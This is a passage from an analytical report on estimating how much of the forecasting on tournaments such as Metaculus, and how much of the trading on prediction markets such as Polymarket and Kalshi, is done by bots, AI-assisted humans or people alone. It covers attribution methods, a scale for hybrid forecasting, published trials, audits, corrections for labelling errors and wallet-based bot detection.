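|---|---|
| None (always answering 50%) | 0.25 |
| People | 0.12 |
| Bots | 0.14 |
| People and bots | 0.11 |

One method, which statisticians call leave-one-out, is to remove each group in turn and measure how much the error rises. Without the bots, the error rises from 0.11 to 0.12, so the bots contribute 0.01. Without the people, it rises to 0.14, so the people contribute 0.03. The bots' share is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.03), or 25%.

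Another method is to start from the uninformed guess, add the groups one at a time, and average each group's gain over the possible orders. This average is called the Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint gain among its contributors. If the bots are added first, they cut the error from 0.25 to 0.14, a gain of 0.11. If they are added after the people, they cut it from 0.12 to 0.11, a gain of 0.01. Their average gain is 0.06. The people's gains are 0.13 and 0.03, which average 0.08. The total gain is 0.14, so the bots' share is 0.06 ÷ 0.14, or 43%.

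The two results differ because people and bots contribute much of the same information. Together they reduce the error by 0.14. Of that reduction, 0.01 requires the bots, 0.03 requires the people, and either group could provide the remaining 0.10 alone. Leave-one-out assigns the 0.10 to neither group, because when one group is removed, the other still provides it. The Shapley value assigns 0.05 of it to each group.

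The right method depends on the decision. Leave-one-out is better for deciding whether to ban bots, because it measures what the platform would lose. If the platform wants to divide credit for the forecast between people and bots, the Shapley value makes more sense, because the bots did provide a lot of the information, even though people could have provided most of it too.

In *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, Kim, Ray and Reich (2024) applied both methods to forecasts of COVID-19 deaths from a hub that combined the work of more than 90 research teams. Their version of the Shapley value skips the step in which the first model joins an empty group, because they see no meaningful way to score "no prediction". With just two groups, skipping that step leaves only the leave-one-out contributions, so the invented bots' figure would return to 25%.

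The 43% therefore depends on using a 50% guess as the starting point. That's defensible for yes-or-no questions, but there are stronger starting points. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No. Someone who knew only this would forecast a 33% chance of Yes every time and have an average squared error of about 0.22. With that forecast as the starting point, the bots' Shapley share would be 41%.

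#### Why similar errors reduce the credit

A forecaster's contribution also depends on who else is in the crowd. If the combined forecast is a simple average of the people's and the bots' probabilities, its squared error is

(people's squared error + bots' squared error + 2 × average product of their errors) ÷ 4

The product is large when both sides are wrong in the same direction on the same questions. In the invented example it must be 0.09, since (0.12 + 0.14 + 2 × 0.09) ÷ 4 = 0.11. If the bots were just as accurate but their mistakes were more independent, so that the product was 0.05, the combined error would fall to 0.09 and the bots' leave-one-out share would rise from 25% to 37.5%.

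Kim and colleagues describe a case in which this effect reversed a ranking. Three models forecast deaths in Massachusetts four weeks ahead in November 2021, with error scores of 20.4, 38.5 and 123.4. The model with the worst score was the most valuable of the three to the combined forecast. Most of the other models in the hub had forecast slightly too few deaths, and it was the only one that had forecast too many. *modelimportance* (2026), which presents software for calculating such contributions, also stresses that a model can be accurate alone and still add little to a group.

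Some bot makers already combine models whose errors have a low correlation with each other. The best open-source bot of spring 2026, nostreambot, includes xAI's Grok for this reason, according to Metaculus.

#### Results from real forecasts

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, has the figures needed for the same calculation. It compares the system's forecasts with market prices, and with the best weighted average of the forecasts and prices, on two sets of questions. MarketLiquid contains questions from actively traded markets, and FB-Market contains market questions from ForecastBench. The last two columns give shares calculated from the errors, again starting from 0.25.

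| Questions | AI's error | Market's error | Combined error | AI's share (leave-one-out) | AI's share (Shapley) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarketLiquid | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 20% | 45% |
| FB-Market | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 129% | 56% |

On MarketLiquid, the AI's forecasts were less accurate than the market's, but an average of the two was more accurate than the market's alone. The most accurate average gave the AI's forecast 33% of the weight, with a 95% interval from 12% to 47%. That weight could also serve as a measure of the AI's share, so the same data support shares of 20%, 33% and 45%, depending on the measure.

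The formula gives the AI a share of 129% on FB-Market because adding the market price made the AI's forecast slightly worse. The market's contribution was therefore negative, and the AI's was larger than the total. When a contribution is negative, it's better to report the changes in error than a percentage.

These figures also don't separate machine forecasts from human ones, because some of the traders behind the market prices are bots. The AI answered questions that had already resolved, so information about outcomes could have leaked into its research, although the report found little sign of this in its checks on ForecastBench questions.

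Human forecasts can also contribute negatively. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), human experts and 20 language models forecast the success of new ventures. Combining the best expert with the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a worse result than the model alone, as did every larger combination tested. These combinations merged forecasts made separately, so people who work with a model while forecasting might still do better.

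### Why more bots can add nothing

Metaculus's spring 2026 test of bot-team size shows that the number of forecasts is a poor measure of how much accuracy they add. Metaculus built teams of different sizes from the top of its bot ranking and compared each with the Pros, as it does with its usual team of ten.

Metaculus reports that the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and the team of four did best. Scores began to fall beyond ten bots and levelled off at around fifty. The team of all 173 was clearly worse than the small teams. The differences among teams of one to ten are well within the noise, so four isn't necessarily the ideal number.

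If ten of these bots and the ten Pros had all answered every question on a platform, the bots would have made 50% of the forecasts. With all 173 bots, that share would have been 95%, but the bots' combined forecast would have been worse than with ten. Anyone using the volume of forecasts to measure the bots' contribution would have thought it had risen when it had fallen.

The decline has two possible causes. Metaculus added bots in order of rank, so the later ones were weaker, and many were also similar to bots already in the team. The test can't separate these effects, but *AIA Forecaster* averaged repeated forecasts from a single system, which were all equally good on average. The error fell sharply from one forecast to five and a little more up to fifteen, and adding forecasts never made it worse. This suggests that the Metaculus scores stopped improving because the bots were similar,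 and got worse because the added bots were weaker.

A low-ranked bot may still be useful, though. Metaculus points out that a bot can be very good in a niche and poor overall, so a team chosen by rank would miss it. Taking the median also gives a weak bot as much weight as a strong one. A platform that weighted bots by their past accuracy might get better forecasts from a large team.

### Matching the weight to the question

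Other possible weights include the amount of money traded, which is the obvious choice on prediction markets, and the prize money won in contests. The table shows the results on the invented platform for the weights covered here. The row for money uses AI spending of $1.40 per forecast, and its second figure includes the hybrids' AI spending.

| Weight | Bots alone | With hybrids | Question it answers |
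|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 15% | 17.5% | How many of the participants are software? |
| Forecasts submitted | 75% | 77.5% | How much of the platform's data comes from machines? |
| Questions covered | 80% | 82% | Who forecasts on the average question? |
| Questions only bots answered | 50% | 50% | How many questions would have no forecast without bots? |
| Influence on a crowd forecast that excludes bots | 0% | 10% | How far do machines determine the published number? |
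| Money spent | 19% | 20% | How much of the cost of forecasting goes to AI? |
| Accuracy added, leave-one-out | 25% | not calculated | How much accuracy would the platform lose without bots, compared with losing the people? |
| Accuracy added, Shapley value | 43% | not calculated | How much credit do bots deserve for the crowd forecast's accuracy? |

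## Telling bots, humans and hybrid teams apart

Calculating the automated share of forecasts requires deciding which ones came from software. The easiest evidence to collect is what each account's owner has declared. Metaculus gives bots separate accounts, and its rules for bot tournaments define fairly precisely what a bot is. But its rules for human contests allow people to use AI, so an account declared as human may belong to someone who has never used a chatbot or someone who copies its answers.

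### What declared labels show

In its Q3 2024 bot tournament, Metaculus let anyone view the questions but accepted forecasts only from bot accounts. Each bot had to submit its own forecasts and comments through the API. The owner could start the program by hand every day but couldn't paste in its output, and wasn't supposed to let their own forecast on a question influence the bot's.

Bots could use anything generally available to human forecasters, including public forecasts on Metaculus and other platforms. A bot that copies a price set by human traders therefore still counts as fully automated. The label identifies what submitted the forecast, but the information in it may come from people.

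Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* bans humans from the loop, requires a comment with each forecast, and limits each user to one prize-eligible bot. Bot makers must also be willing to share their code or a description of the bot, and to let someone from Metaculus inspect the code.

Some of these rules are easier to enforce than others. The one-bot limit stops a maker from entering twenty variants and collecting a prize for the luckiest. The comments let readers check whether the reasoning fits the forecast, but a person could make the forecast and have a language model write the rationale. Inspecting the code can reveal a manual override, but it can't easily prove that the program produced a particular forecast, because language models often give a different answer on each run.

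The schedule may be a better safeguard against human input than any of the written rules. In 2024, questions stayed open for 24 hours, so bot owners had plenty of time to look at each one. In spring 2026, questions were open for only ninety minutes, and an owner who wanted to add their own judgement to every forecast would have had to be available day and night for more than three months.

Prize money gives people a reason to mislabel accounts in both directions. A skilled forecaster could improve a bot's chances in a $50,000 tournament by secretly correcting its forecasts. Someone with a good bot could run it on a human account in the Metaculus Cup, where declared bots can't win prizes. Metaculus can inspect a bot's code to look for secret human help. To check for bots on human accounts, its general rules let it ask winners for proof of identity, but that doesn't show how they made their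 forecasts.

The biggest gap exists even when forecasters are honest. The same rules let people use AI "as long as the final submissions reflect their own decisions and understanding". If someone asks a model for a forecast, finds its argument convincing and enters its 72% unchanged, they have arguably met that condition, and the site labels the forecast as human.

### A scale for hybrids

"Hybrid" covers too many ways of working to be one category. Six levels are enough for most purposes:

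| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Unaided | Nothing | Researches the question and chooses a probability |
| 1. AI search | Finds and summarises information | Chooses a probability |
| 2. AI check | Gives its own probability as a second opinion | Forecasts first, then decides whether to adjust |
| 3. AI draft | Researches the question and gives a first probability | Edits the AI's forecast |
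| 4. Approval | Produces the complete forecast | Accepts or rejects it |
| 5. Bot | Produces and submits the forecast | Makes no decision on the individual forecast |

The level of AI involvement applies to each forecast rather than to the forecaster, because the same person may research an election alone but accept a model's number on petrol prices. To assign a level, a platform needs to know whether an AI gave a probability, whether the person saw it before choosing their own, and whether they changed it.

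Levels 4 and 5 can be hard to distinguish. If a person approves every forecast, the results are the same as if the AI had submitted the forecasts itself. If the person rejects one in five, they affect which forecasts appear on the platform but don't change the numbers in those forecasts. A platform should therefore record how often people reject the AI's forecasts.

Calculating an automated share also requires assigning a degree of automation to each level. A simple convention is to use equal steps of 0.2, from 0 at level 0 to 1 at level 5. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 forecasts: 300 at level 0, 300 at level 1, 150 at level 2, 100 at level 3, 50 at level 4 and 100 at level 5. The automated share is then 32%. Counting every hybrid as half automated would raise it to 40%. Declared bots alone make 10% of the forecasts. Since the steps are arbitrary, the platform should publish the number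 of forecasts at each level so that readers can apply their own values.

### Where the bot's maker belongs

People make many decisions while building a bot. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 builders who had won prizes in recent bot tournaments for *Programming Prescience*. One of the most successful described a question on which the bot loaded the relevant website, took an image of it, counted 29 dots and gave a 90% probability to the answer being 29 cities. The builder had worked hard to make this kind of research possible, but the forecast still belongs at level 5 because no person decided what to forecast on that question.

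Metaculus lets bot makers test their bots on closed questions. But if they preview a bot's forecasts on open or upcoming questions and change the bot in response, Metaculus considers this "effectively having a human in the loop".

Suppose a bot gives the governing party a 30% chance of winning an election. Its maker thinks this is too low, adds a sentence about incumbents' advantages to the prompt, runs the bot again and lets it submit 55%. The maker has in effect edited an AI draft, so the forecast belongs at level 3. If the maker had added the same sentence because the bot had underrated incumbents on several closed questions, the bot's later forecasts would still belong at level 5.

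Some code changes are less clear cases. Adding a module for reading company filings is an ordinary improvement, even if a question about a filing is open, but adding one for a single company's filing the day after a question about it appears looks much more like human involvement. The platform could compare the dates of code changes with the dates of questions, and rerun the older version to see how much the change affected the forecast.

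### SAGE as a worked case

SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events) is a good example of a hybrid system because its developers recorded the human and machine forecasts separately. They built it for the Hybrid Forecasting Competition run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that ran from April to November 2019, with 1,085 users and 398 questions on subjects such as oil prices, flu cases and international conflict.

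#### What people and machines did

The human forecasters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They received $20 a week for making at least five forecasts, including three updates if possible. They chose which questions to answer, entered probabilities with sliders and wrote a justification for each forecast.

On the machine side, statistical models produced forecasts from historical data. Participants saw one of these, an ARIMA model, which extrapolates a series such as an exchange rate from its own past values. A separate program recommended questions to each person based on their past performance and activity, and hid questions that already had enough forecasts. Another combined all the forecasts into one.

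IARPA's rules resembled the ones Metaculus later adopted for bots. Teams could fix bugs in their models, but they couldn't choose the data for an individual question or tune a model by hand.

#### How the test worked

The SAGE team randomly assigned 547 people to three conditions. A separate evaluation team ran a control group of 538 people from the same pool on a different platform.

| Condition | People | What they saw | Mean error | 25th percentile of error |
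|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (control) | 538 | No charts or model forecasts | −0.021 | −0.486 |
| B | 190 | Historical data and news | 0.051 | −0.472 |
| C | 158 | The same data plus ARIMA forecasts | 0.039 | −0.537 |
| D | 199 | The same, with models they could adjust | 0.002 | −0.508 |

On average, people who could see model forecasts did no better than the control group, but skilled forecasters did benefit. On questions with data charts, skilled forecasters who saw model forecasts scored −0.618, compared with −0.545 in the control group. These are Brier scores standardised for each question, so zero is average and lower is better.

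People in condition D rarely used the interactive features, which is a reason not to count everyone with access to AI as a hybrid. People in conditions C and D made 66% of the forecasts on SAGE, but model forecasts were available for only 177 of the 398 questions. If people had spread their forecasts evenly across questions, only 29% of all SAGE forecasts would have been made with a model forecast on screen.

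#### How SAGE combined the forecasts

For each question, SAGE kept the most recent 40% of the human forecasts and gave the newest ones the most weight. It also gave more weight to people who had been accurate, who updated often in small steps, or who wrote longer justifications with more sources. It then adjusted the result for over- or underconfidence.

The best version gave a model's forecast the weight of eight forecasters of average skill on questions with a data series, and of four on other questions. If 24 average forecasters had answered a question about exchange rates, the model would have had 8 ÷ 32, or 25%, of the weight. If only two had answered, it would have had 80%. The machine share of the published forecast could therefore rise just because fewer people answered a question.

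#### How much the machines helped

SAGE's best method had an average Brier score of 0.3065, about 10% lower than the 0.3398 of the best control method. (This version of the score runs from 0 to 2, so the numbers aren't comparable with Brier scores that run from 0 to 1.)

To find out where the improvement came from, Benjamin and colleagues recalculated the results one step at a time. Combining the control group's human forecasts using SAGE's method gave about 31% of the improvement. Adding the SAGE participants' forecasts raised this to about 97%, and adding the machine forecasts directly to the combination supplied the rest.

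The 3% this leaves for the machines may understate their contribution, because many SAGE participants had seen model forecasts before making their own. But adding those participants also roughly doubled the number of people, which could have improved the combined forecast without any machine influence. The trial shows that the whole system beat the control group, but it can't establish what share of the improvement came from automation.

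In a separate analysis of the questions for which the team's strongest model was available, showing people model forecasts improved their combined Brier score by 6%, and including the model directly improved it by another 2–3 percentage points. Neither effect was statistically significant by itself. The models helped more when the researchers randomly removed human forecasts, which suggests that a hybrid system could cover more questions with the same number of people.

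The separate records are also useful for later research. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), for example, reuses 1,055 forecasts by 111 people on 52 of the competition's questions. A platform that stored only the final combined forecasts couldn't have supplied them.

### Trials with language models

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested assistants that could discuss a question with users, which the statistical models in SAGE couldn't do. The 24–28% improvement that Metaculus cites comes from this experiment. In November 2023, they recruited 1,152 people online and asked them six numerical questions, such as the closing value of a share index at the end of the year. They kept 991 for the analysis after removing people who failed an attention check or didn't use the assistant they had been given.

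One group had GPT-4 Turbo instructed to follow good forecasting practice. Another had the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar events have happened before). The control group had an older, weaker model that was told not to forecast. Average standardised errors were 0.68 with the good assistant, 0.64 with the deliberately bad one and 0.89 in the control group. The 28% improvement over the control group was therefore in the group with the bad assistant, although the difference between that group and the one with the good assistant wasn't statistically significant.

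One question had a large effect on this result. Without it, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%. Even bad advice may have helped because some people's guesses were wildly wrong. Before the researchers limited the influence of outliers, the groups' results differed by up to a factor of 1,000 on some questions. The control group also had an AI, so the trial doesn't compare using AI with using none.

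People could use their assistants however they liked, so the trial's averages mix several levels of the hybrid scale. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, tried to separate different ways of working. Her pilot used 30 live questions from Polymarket and sorted people with AI access into three styles after the fact. Scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100:

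| Group | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Automators, who adopted the model's answer with little added reasoning | 24 | 10.4 |
| Validators, who used the model to check a prior guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Cyborgs, who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 5.5 |

The 42 hybrid forecasters had an average score of about 13.6, only slightly better than people without AI, but scores differed between the styles. Validators scored worse than the 25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Automators can't simply have copied the models' standalone forecasts, because even the weakest model, at 7.1, scored better than they did.

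These results are weak evidence that one style is better than another. Two of the groups had only nine people, and participants worked in teams of three, so the forecasts within a team may not have been independent. Ming also excluded one participant with a negative Brier score, which is impossible and suggests a data error. She describes the study as preliminary and plans a larger one.

The pilot is still useful for the hybrid scale. Ming gave another 30 people a model that responded with questions instead of answers, and the would-be Automators among them scored 14.9, about the same as people without AI. A platform could limit how much people automate by providing such an assistant, though it couldn't stop them from using another model.

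### Finding hidden AI use

A platform can start by asking its human forecasters how much they rely on AI. Metaculus already surveys bot makers after each season. Its autumn 2025 survey was answered by 39 developers, of whom 29 had won prizes, and its spring 2026 survey by 58, of whom 48 had a bot in the main tournament. That tournament had 111 outside bots, so the 48 answers would cover 43% of them if each maker had one bot.

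In spring, Metaculus asked bot makers which models and research services their bots used, how the bots combined forecasts, what each question cost and how many model calls it took. It also asked about team size, development hours, the number of versions that had forecast live, and whether the makers had done significant manual review of the bot's outputs. Performance had a correlation of 0.32 with development hours and zero with manual review, but none of the 33 features Metaculus tested was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

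The answers probably overrepresent successful makers, because winners have to complete the survey to receive their prizes. Since autumn 2025, Metaculus has also made anyone who skips it ineligible for prizes the next season. This gives unsuccessful makers a reason to respond if they plan to return, but not if they have given up.

These surveys were also not designed to find hidden hybrids. They don't cover people on ordinary accounts, and the question about manual review doesn't distinguish between old outputs, which makers may study freely, and forecasts on open questions. It would be better to ask makers whether they had ever changed a bot because of a forecast they saw while the question was still open, and to ask people how many of their last ten forecasts they made after seeing an AI's probability. Questions about specific forecasts give more usable answers than asking whether someone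 "uses AI".

People may lie if telling the truth could lose them a prize, so platforms may also want to use activity logs. These can show whether a forecast came through the API and how often an account changed it, but not whether someone consulted a chatbot in another browser tab. A platform with its own AI assistant can record more, including the probability the assistant gave and the one the person then entered.

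Timing is most useful for finding unattended programs on human accounts. An account that forecasts at 3 a.m. every night, always a few seconds after new questions open, is probably a bot. Timing is much less useful for finding hybrids, because a person who pastes in an AI's number after ten seconds can have the same timing as one who makes a quick guess. The same problem affects attempts to identify bots from trading records.

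Auditing a random sample of forecasts can give the best evidence. An auditor could ask each forecast's owner to reconstruct how they made it, using notes, chat histories and program logs. Dhawka and colleagues did something similar when they asked builders to explain how a bot made its forecast on a single question. Each builder received a $100 gift card for an interview of up to an hour. The sample wasn't random, because all the builders were prize winners who had agreed to talk.

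At that rate, auditing 100 accounts would cost $10,000 in payments alone. If 35 of them relied on AI, the 95% interval for the share of AI users across the whole platform would run from about 26% to 44%. Refusals could add a large bias. If 40% of all users rely on AI, and half of them agree to an audit compared with 80% of everyone else, only 29% of the people audited would be AI users.

Combining methods therefore makes sense. A platform can label all accounts with a method that takes little effort, such as a survey or logs, and audit a smaller sample to find out how often those labels are wrong.

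### Correcting for labelling errors

Two rates, sensitivity and specificity, are enough to correct an estimate of the share of accounts that belong to AI users. Sensitivity is the fraction of AI users whom the method labels as AI users, and specificity is the fraction of other people whom it labels as not using AI. Both require a fixed definition of "AI user", such as anyone who usually works at level 3 or above.

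The observed share contains the AI users the method finds and the other people it mislabels:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a method has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If it labels 35% of accounts as AI users, the true share is (0.35 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 40%. If it labels 8%, the true share is 4%.

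The correction raises the estimate in one case and lowers it in the other because the balance of errors depends on how many accounts use AI. When 40% do, the method misses 8 AI users in every 100 accounts and wrongly labels 3 others as AI users. When only 4% do, it misses fewer than 1 and wrongly labels almost 5. The two kinds of error cancel out when 20% of accounts use AI.

Small shares are very sensitive to the estimate of specificity. This table shows the corrected share if sensitivity stays at 80%:

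| Observed share | Specificity 93% | Specificity 95% | Specificity 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.4% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| 35% | 38.4% | 40.0% | 41.6% |

The share of AI users, corrected for labelling errors, is the observed share minus the false positive rate, divided by sensitivity plus specificity minus 100%. If specificity is 95%, an observed share below 5% would give a negative result, which would mean that the error rates were wrong or the sample was unlucky. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, the labels are no better than chance and the correction is impossible because the denominator is zero. Measuring a specificity of 95% to within two percentage points would take audits of about 460 people who don't use AI.

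Declared bot labels on an ordinary site probably have a specificity close to 100%, because people have little reason to register as bots. The formula then reduces to the observed share divided by sensitivity. If 6% of accounts are declared bots and an audit finds that 60% of bots declare themselves, the true share of bots is 10%.

The formula also works for surveys that protect people's privacy by adding random answers. Each person secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" on heads, and answers truthfully on tails, so no individual "yes" proves that the person uses AI. AI users always answer yes, so sensitivity is 100%. Other people answer no half the time, so specificity is 50%. If 60% of all answers are yes, the true share is (0.60 + 0.50 − 1) ÷ (1 + 0.50 − 1), or 20%. The correction doubles any random error in the observed share, so the estimate has a larger sampling error.

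### Why the correction can fail for volume

The error rates for accounts don't necessarily apply to forecasts. Suppose 40 of a platform's 100 accounts use AI, and the method again has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It finds 32 of the AI users, who make 50 forecasts each. The 8 it misses make 200 each. The other 60 accounts make 20 forecasts each, and the method wrongly labels 3 of them as AI users.

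| Accounts | Forecasts | Labelled as AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 32 lighter AI users | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 8 heavy AI users | 1,600 | 0 |
| 60 other people | 1,200 | 60 |
| Total | 4,400 | 1,660 |

The correction works for accounts, raising the observed share from 35% to 40%. For forecasts, it raises the observed share from 38% (1,660 ÷ 4,400) to 44%, well short of the true share of 73%.

The formula fails because the method finds 80% of the AI users but only 50% of their forecasts. Using 50% as the sensitivity gives the correct 73%. If the 8 missed accounts had been no more active than the other AI users, the account error rates would also have worked for forecast volume. The bias can also go the other way, for example if heavy users are easier to identify because they leave more evidence in the logs.

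Heavy users may well be harder to identify on a platform with prizes, since those who rely on AI the most have the most to lose from admitting it. An auditor correcting a share of forecasts should therefore sample forecasts instead of accounts, so that each person appears in proportion to their activity. The auditor could also divide accounts into light, medium and heavy users and correct each group separately. The heavy group may be small enough to audit completely, which would remove most of the uncertainty about volume.

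## Estimating the automated share of trading on prediction markets

Software probably places most of the trades on Polymarket, but it accounts for a much smaller share of the money. Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026) attributes 63% of trades and 28% of the money to the 0.5% of wallets that behave like machines. Wallets aren't labelled as human or automated, so Bitquery, a blockchain data company, had to infer this from how they trade.

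### Why markets are harder than tournaments

Unlike Metaculus, Polymarket has no separate bot accounts, and 0xinsider's *880 Bots, 9,702 Humans* notes that none of the registration form, the API or the blockchain marks an account as a bot. Polymarket's trades are public, but according to the Pew Research Center (2026), Kalshi doesn't make this kind of user data available.

People trade on Polymarket through accounts called wallets. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) points out that one person may use several wallets, and several people may share one. A bot that rotates through 24 wallets, using each for an hour a day, would look like 24 part-time traders. Three friends in different time zones who share a wallet could look like a bot trading around the clock.

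Many trading bots don't forecast anything. A market maker might offer to buy a contract at 59 cents and sell it at 61. If traders accept both offers, it earns 2 cents whatever the outcome. An arbitrage bot looks for inconsistent prices. If Yes costs 55 cents and No costs 42, buying both costs 97 cents and is certain to pay $1. *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* (Chepkova, 2026) describes bots racing to exploit gaps like these. DL News reports a study that estimated arbitrage profits on Polymarket at almost $40 million in a year.

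Some market-making bots also forecast. Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2021), in *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections*, designed one that sets its prices using a statistical model's forecasts. If the model gives an outcome a 50% chance, the bot offers to buy at 49 cents and sell at 51. Trading records alone can't show whether a quote came from a model like this or from copying the current price.

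Automated trading on prediction markets is much older than language models. Sethi and colleagues describe it as extremely common on Intrade, an earlier exchange, while PredictIt banned it. The share of trading done by bots can therefore differ greatly between exchanges just because their rules differ.

### Heavy traders on Kalshi

Kalshi gave Crane and Strumpf (2026) unpublished, anonymised records of every trade in its election markets from October 4 to November 5, 2024, for their paper *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*. The records covered $338 million of purchases. Traders with more than 5,000 trades were 0.2% of users and accounted for 78.7% of the dollar volume.

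A trader who made 5,000 trades in those 33 days would have averaged 152 a day, or one every nine and a half minutes around the clock. That suggests automation, and Crane and Strumpf say such traders either watch the markets continuously or trade by algorithm. But the data don't show which traders are bots, and one large order can match several smaller ones. If Kalshi's records count each match as a trade, a person could also pass 5,000 by placing 40 orders a day that each matched four others.

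Some bots will also have made fewer than 5,000 trades. The automated share could therefore be higher or lower than 78.7%, which measures how concentrated the trading was.

Some evidence also suggests that much of this volume wasn't simple betting on a winner. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and about four fifths of that came from traders who held positions on both sides of a contract. This is consistent with market making, but also with people changing their minds about the election.

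### What the Polymarket archive allows

Researchers can study Polymarket without the company's help, because it settles trades on a public blockchain. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) provides an archive of 1.2 billion trades from November 2022 to April 2026. Each record gives the time, market, price, amount and the wallets on both sides. It also identifies the maker, whose offer was already waiting, and the taker, who accepted it.

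A researcher can use these records to work out when each wallet is active, how fast it trades and whom it trades with. Trades from one order share a transaction code, so the researcher can count them as a single action. This avoids the problem with the Kalshi trade counts.

In about 53% of the archive's records, the taker is one of two addresses that Polymarket uses to route orders. Anyone counting bots could mistake these addresses for two very active traders. Removing these records cuts the total volume from $60.9 billion to $28.6 billion.

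Polymarket matches orders on its own servers and records only completed trades on the blockchain, so the archive has no unfilled or cancelled offers. This hides a lot of what market makers do, since a bot may revise its prices many times for every trade it completes.

### Building a rule from trading records

The simplest rule is to label every wallet above some trading frequency as a bot. Pew Research Center sampled wallets from busy markets and followed 11,989 active ones for six weeks in early summer 2026. The median user made 46 trades on 10 active days, so a wallet with thousands of trades a day stands out.

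Where to draw the line is much less clear. Bitquery sorted wallets by how long they typically wait between orders. Adding up its groups shows what different cut-offs would give:

| Wallets count as bots if their typical gap is | Wallets | Share of trades |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 7,564 | 28% |
| Under 5 seconds | 29,240 | 58% |
| Under 30 seconds | 74,576 | 76% |
| Under 5 minutes | 227,704 | 93% |

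Trading frequency alone can produce nearly any estimate of the automated share, depending on the cut-off. Someone who opens the website on Saturdays and places five quick bets on football will have a typical gap of a few seconds between trades, so the longer cut-offs almost certainly include many people.

Activity around the clock is better evidence of automation because people have to sleep. A researcher can count a wallet as automated only if it has placed orders in every hour of the day. This excludes people who bet only on Saturdays, but it also excludes bots that run for only part of the day.

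Reaction time can help identify automated traders in markets with a clear trigger. In football markets, for example, a goal can change the odds, and a wallet that repeatedly trades within a second of one is probably automated. Only takers should count in this test. The blockchain records a trade's maker and taker at the same moment, but the maker may have posted the offer an hour earlier and failed to withdraw it before a faster trader accepted it.

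The route an order took can also suggest whether a bot placed it. Marino, Naviglio and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens*, used this evidence to study 655,770 tokens created in September 2025 on Pump.fun, a site where anyone can create a cryptocurrency token and others can trade it. The blockchain's logs show whether a trade came through the Pump.fun website or called the underlying program directly. Marino and colleagues label direct calls as bot trades and calculate the bot share for each token. They found that tokens with mostly bot-like trading were less likely to succeed once they had passed the early stages.

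This rule is neat because it labels individual trades and doesn't require a cut-off. But it identifies how a trade was placed, not who made the decision. A person who trades by hand through another company's app may count as a bot, and a program that clicks buttons on the website counts as a person.

A similar test works badly on Polymarket. Bitquery checked which wallets had no profile in Polymarket's public directory and so had probably never used the website. Only 9.6% of the wallets that traded around the clock lacked a profile, compared with 14.6% of all wallets. If those round-the-clock wallets are bots, a rule that flags wallets without profiles would miss about nine out of ten of them.

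Bots can also be designed to look human. *Demystifying Solana Bots* (2026) catalogues trading programs on Solana, the blockchain that Pump.fun runs on, and describes some that randomise the timing and size of their orders and spread them over many addresses. Any rule that identifies bots by their regular timing would miss at least some of these.

### Direct estimates for Polymarket

Bitquery combined two of these signals, counting a wallet as machine-run if, in at least one month, it placed orders in all 24 hours of some day and had a median gap of under 60 seconds between orders. It applied this test to 1.65 billion trades by 2.35 million wallets between September 1, 2025 and August 19, 2026, and classified 12,685 wallets as machine-run.

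It also published two variants of the rule:

| Rule | Wallets | Share of trades | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule: passing in one month labels the wallet's whole record | 12,685 | 63.1% | 28.3% |
| Only the months in which a wallet passed | – | 56.5% | 23.9% |
| Timing every fill instead of every order | 17,329 | – | 44.1% |

Bitquery prefers to time orders rather than fills (completed matches), because a large waiting offer can keep filling while its owner is asleep. The machines' estimated share of the money is either 28% or 44%, depending on which is timed.

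Machines made up a larger share of trades than of money traded because their trades were smaller. The figures imply that the average trade by other wallets was about four times as large as the average machine trade. Bots also seem to concentrate on fast markets. Machines accounted for 55% of the money traded when a market had less than 15 minutes left before settling, but 16% when it had more than a week left. The 16% figure is more relevant to how far bots set the odds of next year's election.

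#### How reliable are the labels?

Bitquery calls its estimate a floor because the rule misses bots that are slow or take breaks. The main figure isn't quite a floor, though, because if a person automated their trading in March, the bets they placed by hand in January would also be counted as machine trades.

The rule is also easier to meet than it sounds. A wallet needs only one order in each hour of a single day and a short median gap between orders over the month. Someone who stayed up for a whole day during an election and often placed several orders in quick succession could meet it.

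The count of machine wallets is very sensitive to mistakes like this. If 0.54% of human wallets passed by accident, they would account for every wallet counted as a machine. The machine share of trades is much less sensitive to them, because the busiest wallets are hard to explain as human trading. One of them, swisstony, made 5.7 million trades, or about 16,000 a day.

Bitquery checked that its volumes matched another data provider's and that traders' gains and losses cancelled out. These checks show that it read the trades correctly but leave the accuracy of its trader labels untested. It gives no error rates for those labels, so the correction for labelling errors can't be applied.

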